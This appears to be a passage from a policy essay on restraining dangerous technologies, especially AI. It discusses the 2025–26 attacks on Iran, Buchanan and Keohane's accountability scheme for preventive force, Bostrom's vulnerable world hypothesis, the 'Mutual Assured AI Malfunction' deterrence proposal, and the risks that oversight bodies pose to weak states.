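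The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran replied that inspections could not resume until the United States lifted its military threat (JNS, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026). This reply would suit a government with something to hide, but a country at war also has real reasons to keep foreigners away from its remaining sites.

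Nobody outside Iran can say whether the attacks hastened or delayed a bomb. They reduced Iran's ability to build one but probably gave it a stronger reason to want one, since nobody has bombed a nuclear-armed North Korea. The New Arab puts the death toll of the war that began in February at 8,000 or more.

### Making attackers answer for their claims

Buchanan and Keohane's *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), written soon after the invasion of Iraq, proposes a way to control preventive force, meaning military action against a danger that is not yet imminent. They did not want to ban it outright, because a ban might stop states from preventing a massacre. Under their proposal, a state that wants to attack first must sign a contract with a diverse group of other states, present its evidence to the Security Council, and agree to an impartial investigation afterwards. If the investigators find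 that the danger was not real or that the attack did disproportionate harm, the attacker faces a penalty. States that opposed an attack also face penalties if they turn out to have been wrong.

A powerful attacker could refuse to pay, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it put the money in escrow beforehand, as the United States and Iran did when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. The Council could also agree in advance to treat votes on the investigation as procedural, which would remove the veto. If a veto blocked the attack itself, the state proposing it could take its case to a coalition of democracies, under similar rules.

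The scheme might have led the American government to look harder at its evidence in 2003, because the government would have lost billions of dollars if investigators found no weapons. But it would have had to accept the scheme first, and it had little reason to. Banta (2020) goes further and calls such proposals a "folly" in his article's subtitle.

The scheme has particular problems when applied to a technology that could kill everyone. Like compensation, a penalty for wrongly blocking an attack would be useless after an extinction. If an attack destroyed a data centre before its owners had trained anything, investigators might never learn whether the result would have been dangerous. A coalition of democracies would also be poorly placed to judge the case, since the accused could be its most powerful member.

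Governments did not build such a system. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) predicted that a consensus for another preventive war would be "close to impossible" after the Iraq war. Twenty years later, the United States attacked Iran without such a consensus.

### Policing everyone

Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) makes the best-known argument for much stronger powers of compulsion. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main example, "easy nukes", physicists discover in the 1930s that anyone can make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in ten million wanted to use such a bomb, a world of 8 billion would have 800 bombers, and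 no treaty between governments would stop them.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent their citizens from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably settle disputes between states, and people have a wide range of motives, including terrible ones. The remedies would be preventive policing that almost nobody could evade and global governance strong enough to make every state cooperate. As an example of such policing, he describes a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and computers alert officers to suspicious behaviour.

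He concludes that if a black ball came out, a world without these powers might have no time to create them. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true or that anyone should build the panopticon now, and he discusses the risk of tyranny himself.

The obvious objection is that a world government strong enough to control dangerous technology could do as much harm as the technology itself. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008, in a book that Bostrom co-edited, that totalitarian states have tended to collapse partly because their subjects and leaders could see freer and richer countries elsewhere. A totalitarian world government would have no such neighbours and might last indefinitely. It would also fail Buchanan and Keohane's test of openness, because people under constant surveillance could hardly challenge those watching them.

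Bostrom's argument for watching everybody applies only to the most extreme black balls, which anyone could use at home. As long as dangerous AI training needs thousands of chips, an overseer could watch chip factories and data centres rather than people's homes. If the training gets much cheaper, his argument will become harder to avoid.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think great powers may restrain each other without an overseer. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction. If a state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals might start by spying, then corrupt the training run or launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power supply, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. They argue that a state that expects this will not make the attempt, and that this is already roughly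 the situation. They want governments to make it more stable, for instance by building data centres far from cities and agreeing on what would provoke an attack.

Its critics, including analysts at RAND, doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence works. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack and destroys a country, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when nobody can be sure how close it is. Sabotage may also only cause a delay, because the owner could disperse the chips or keep copies of the model elsewhere.

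The threat would also have to be very reliable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state would gain 200 from dominance and lose 40 if sabotage stopped it. It will hold back only if sabotage is more than 83 per cent likely to work (200 divided by 240). The attacks on Iran are not encouraging. Two of the world's most capable air forces wrecked the buildings but then could not account for 440 kilograms of uranium. Sabotage may be even less reliable against software, because files are much easier to copy than uranium.

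Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that sabotage will happen whether or not anyone approves, so governments may as well agree on limits. This seems right but incomplete. A threat is justifiable only if the other side can comply, and a state can't show that it has stopped unless somebody can check. Deterrence of this kind therefore needs much the same verification as a treaty. It also leaves the decision to a few powerful governments. Malawi can't sabotage anyone's data centre, but it would share the consequences if another country's sabotage led to war.

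### The fear of a great-power club

Weak states have reason to worry about oversight as well as its absence. *Will international AI alignment cooperation trump the rights of weaker countries?*, a short post on an online forum, suggests that if the great powers need each other's help to control AI, they may stop objecting to how each treats its weaker neighbours. The United States might say less about Tibet or Taiwan to keep China in an agreement. The post offers no evidence, but something similar has happened before. In 1971 President Nixon refused to condemn the Pakistani army's mass killings in what is now Bangladesh, partly because Pakistan's president was carrying his secret messages to Beijing.

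Weak states are a majority in most international bodies, and Buchanan and Keohane think powerful states generally threaten them less inside such bodies than when acting outside them. The attacks on Iraq in 2003 and on Iran since 2025 support this, because the Security Council authorized neither. But membership alone gives weak states little protection. Buchanan and Keohane cite the World Bank, which has long been highly accountable, though mainly to its largest donors.

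An overseer would be less open to this abuse if its rules applied first to the states furthest ahead in developing the technology, if countries without the technology had votes on its council, and if it had to publish its evidence before punishing anyone. Small countries would see a body that inspected only them as a politer form of imperial rule, and they would have good reason to resist it. Even David Luban's argument that states have a responsibility to humanity requires powerful states to be answerable too.

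In practice, other states could compel the United States or China only by fairly mild means. Nobody can safely bomb either country, and each can veto UN sanctions against itself. But the Netherlands could refuse to sell the machines that print advanced chips, and the European Union could close its market to a company that rejected inspection. Both would lose money and might face retaliation. A small group of rich countries with something to withhold could probably bear that together, but one acting alone would probably give in.
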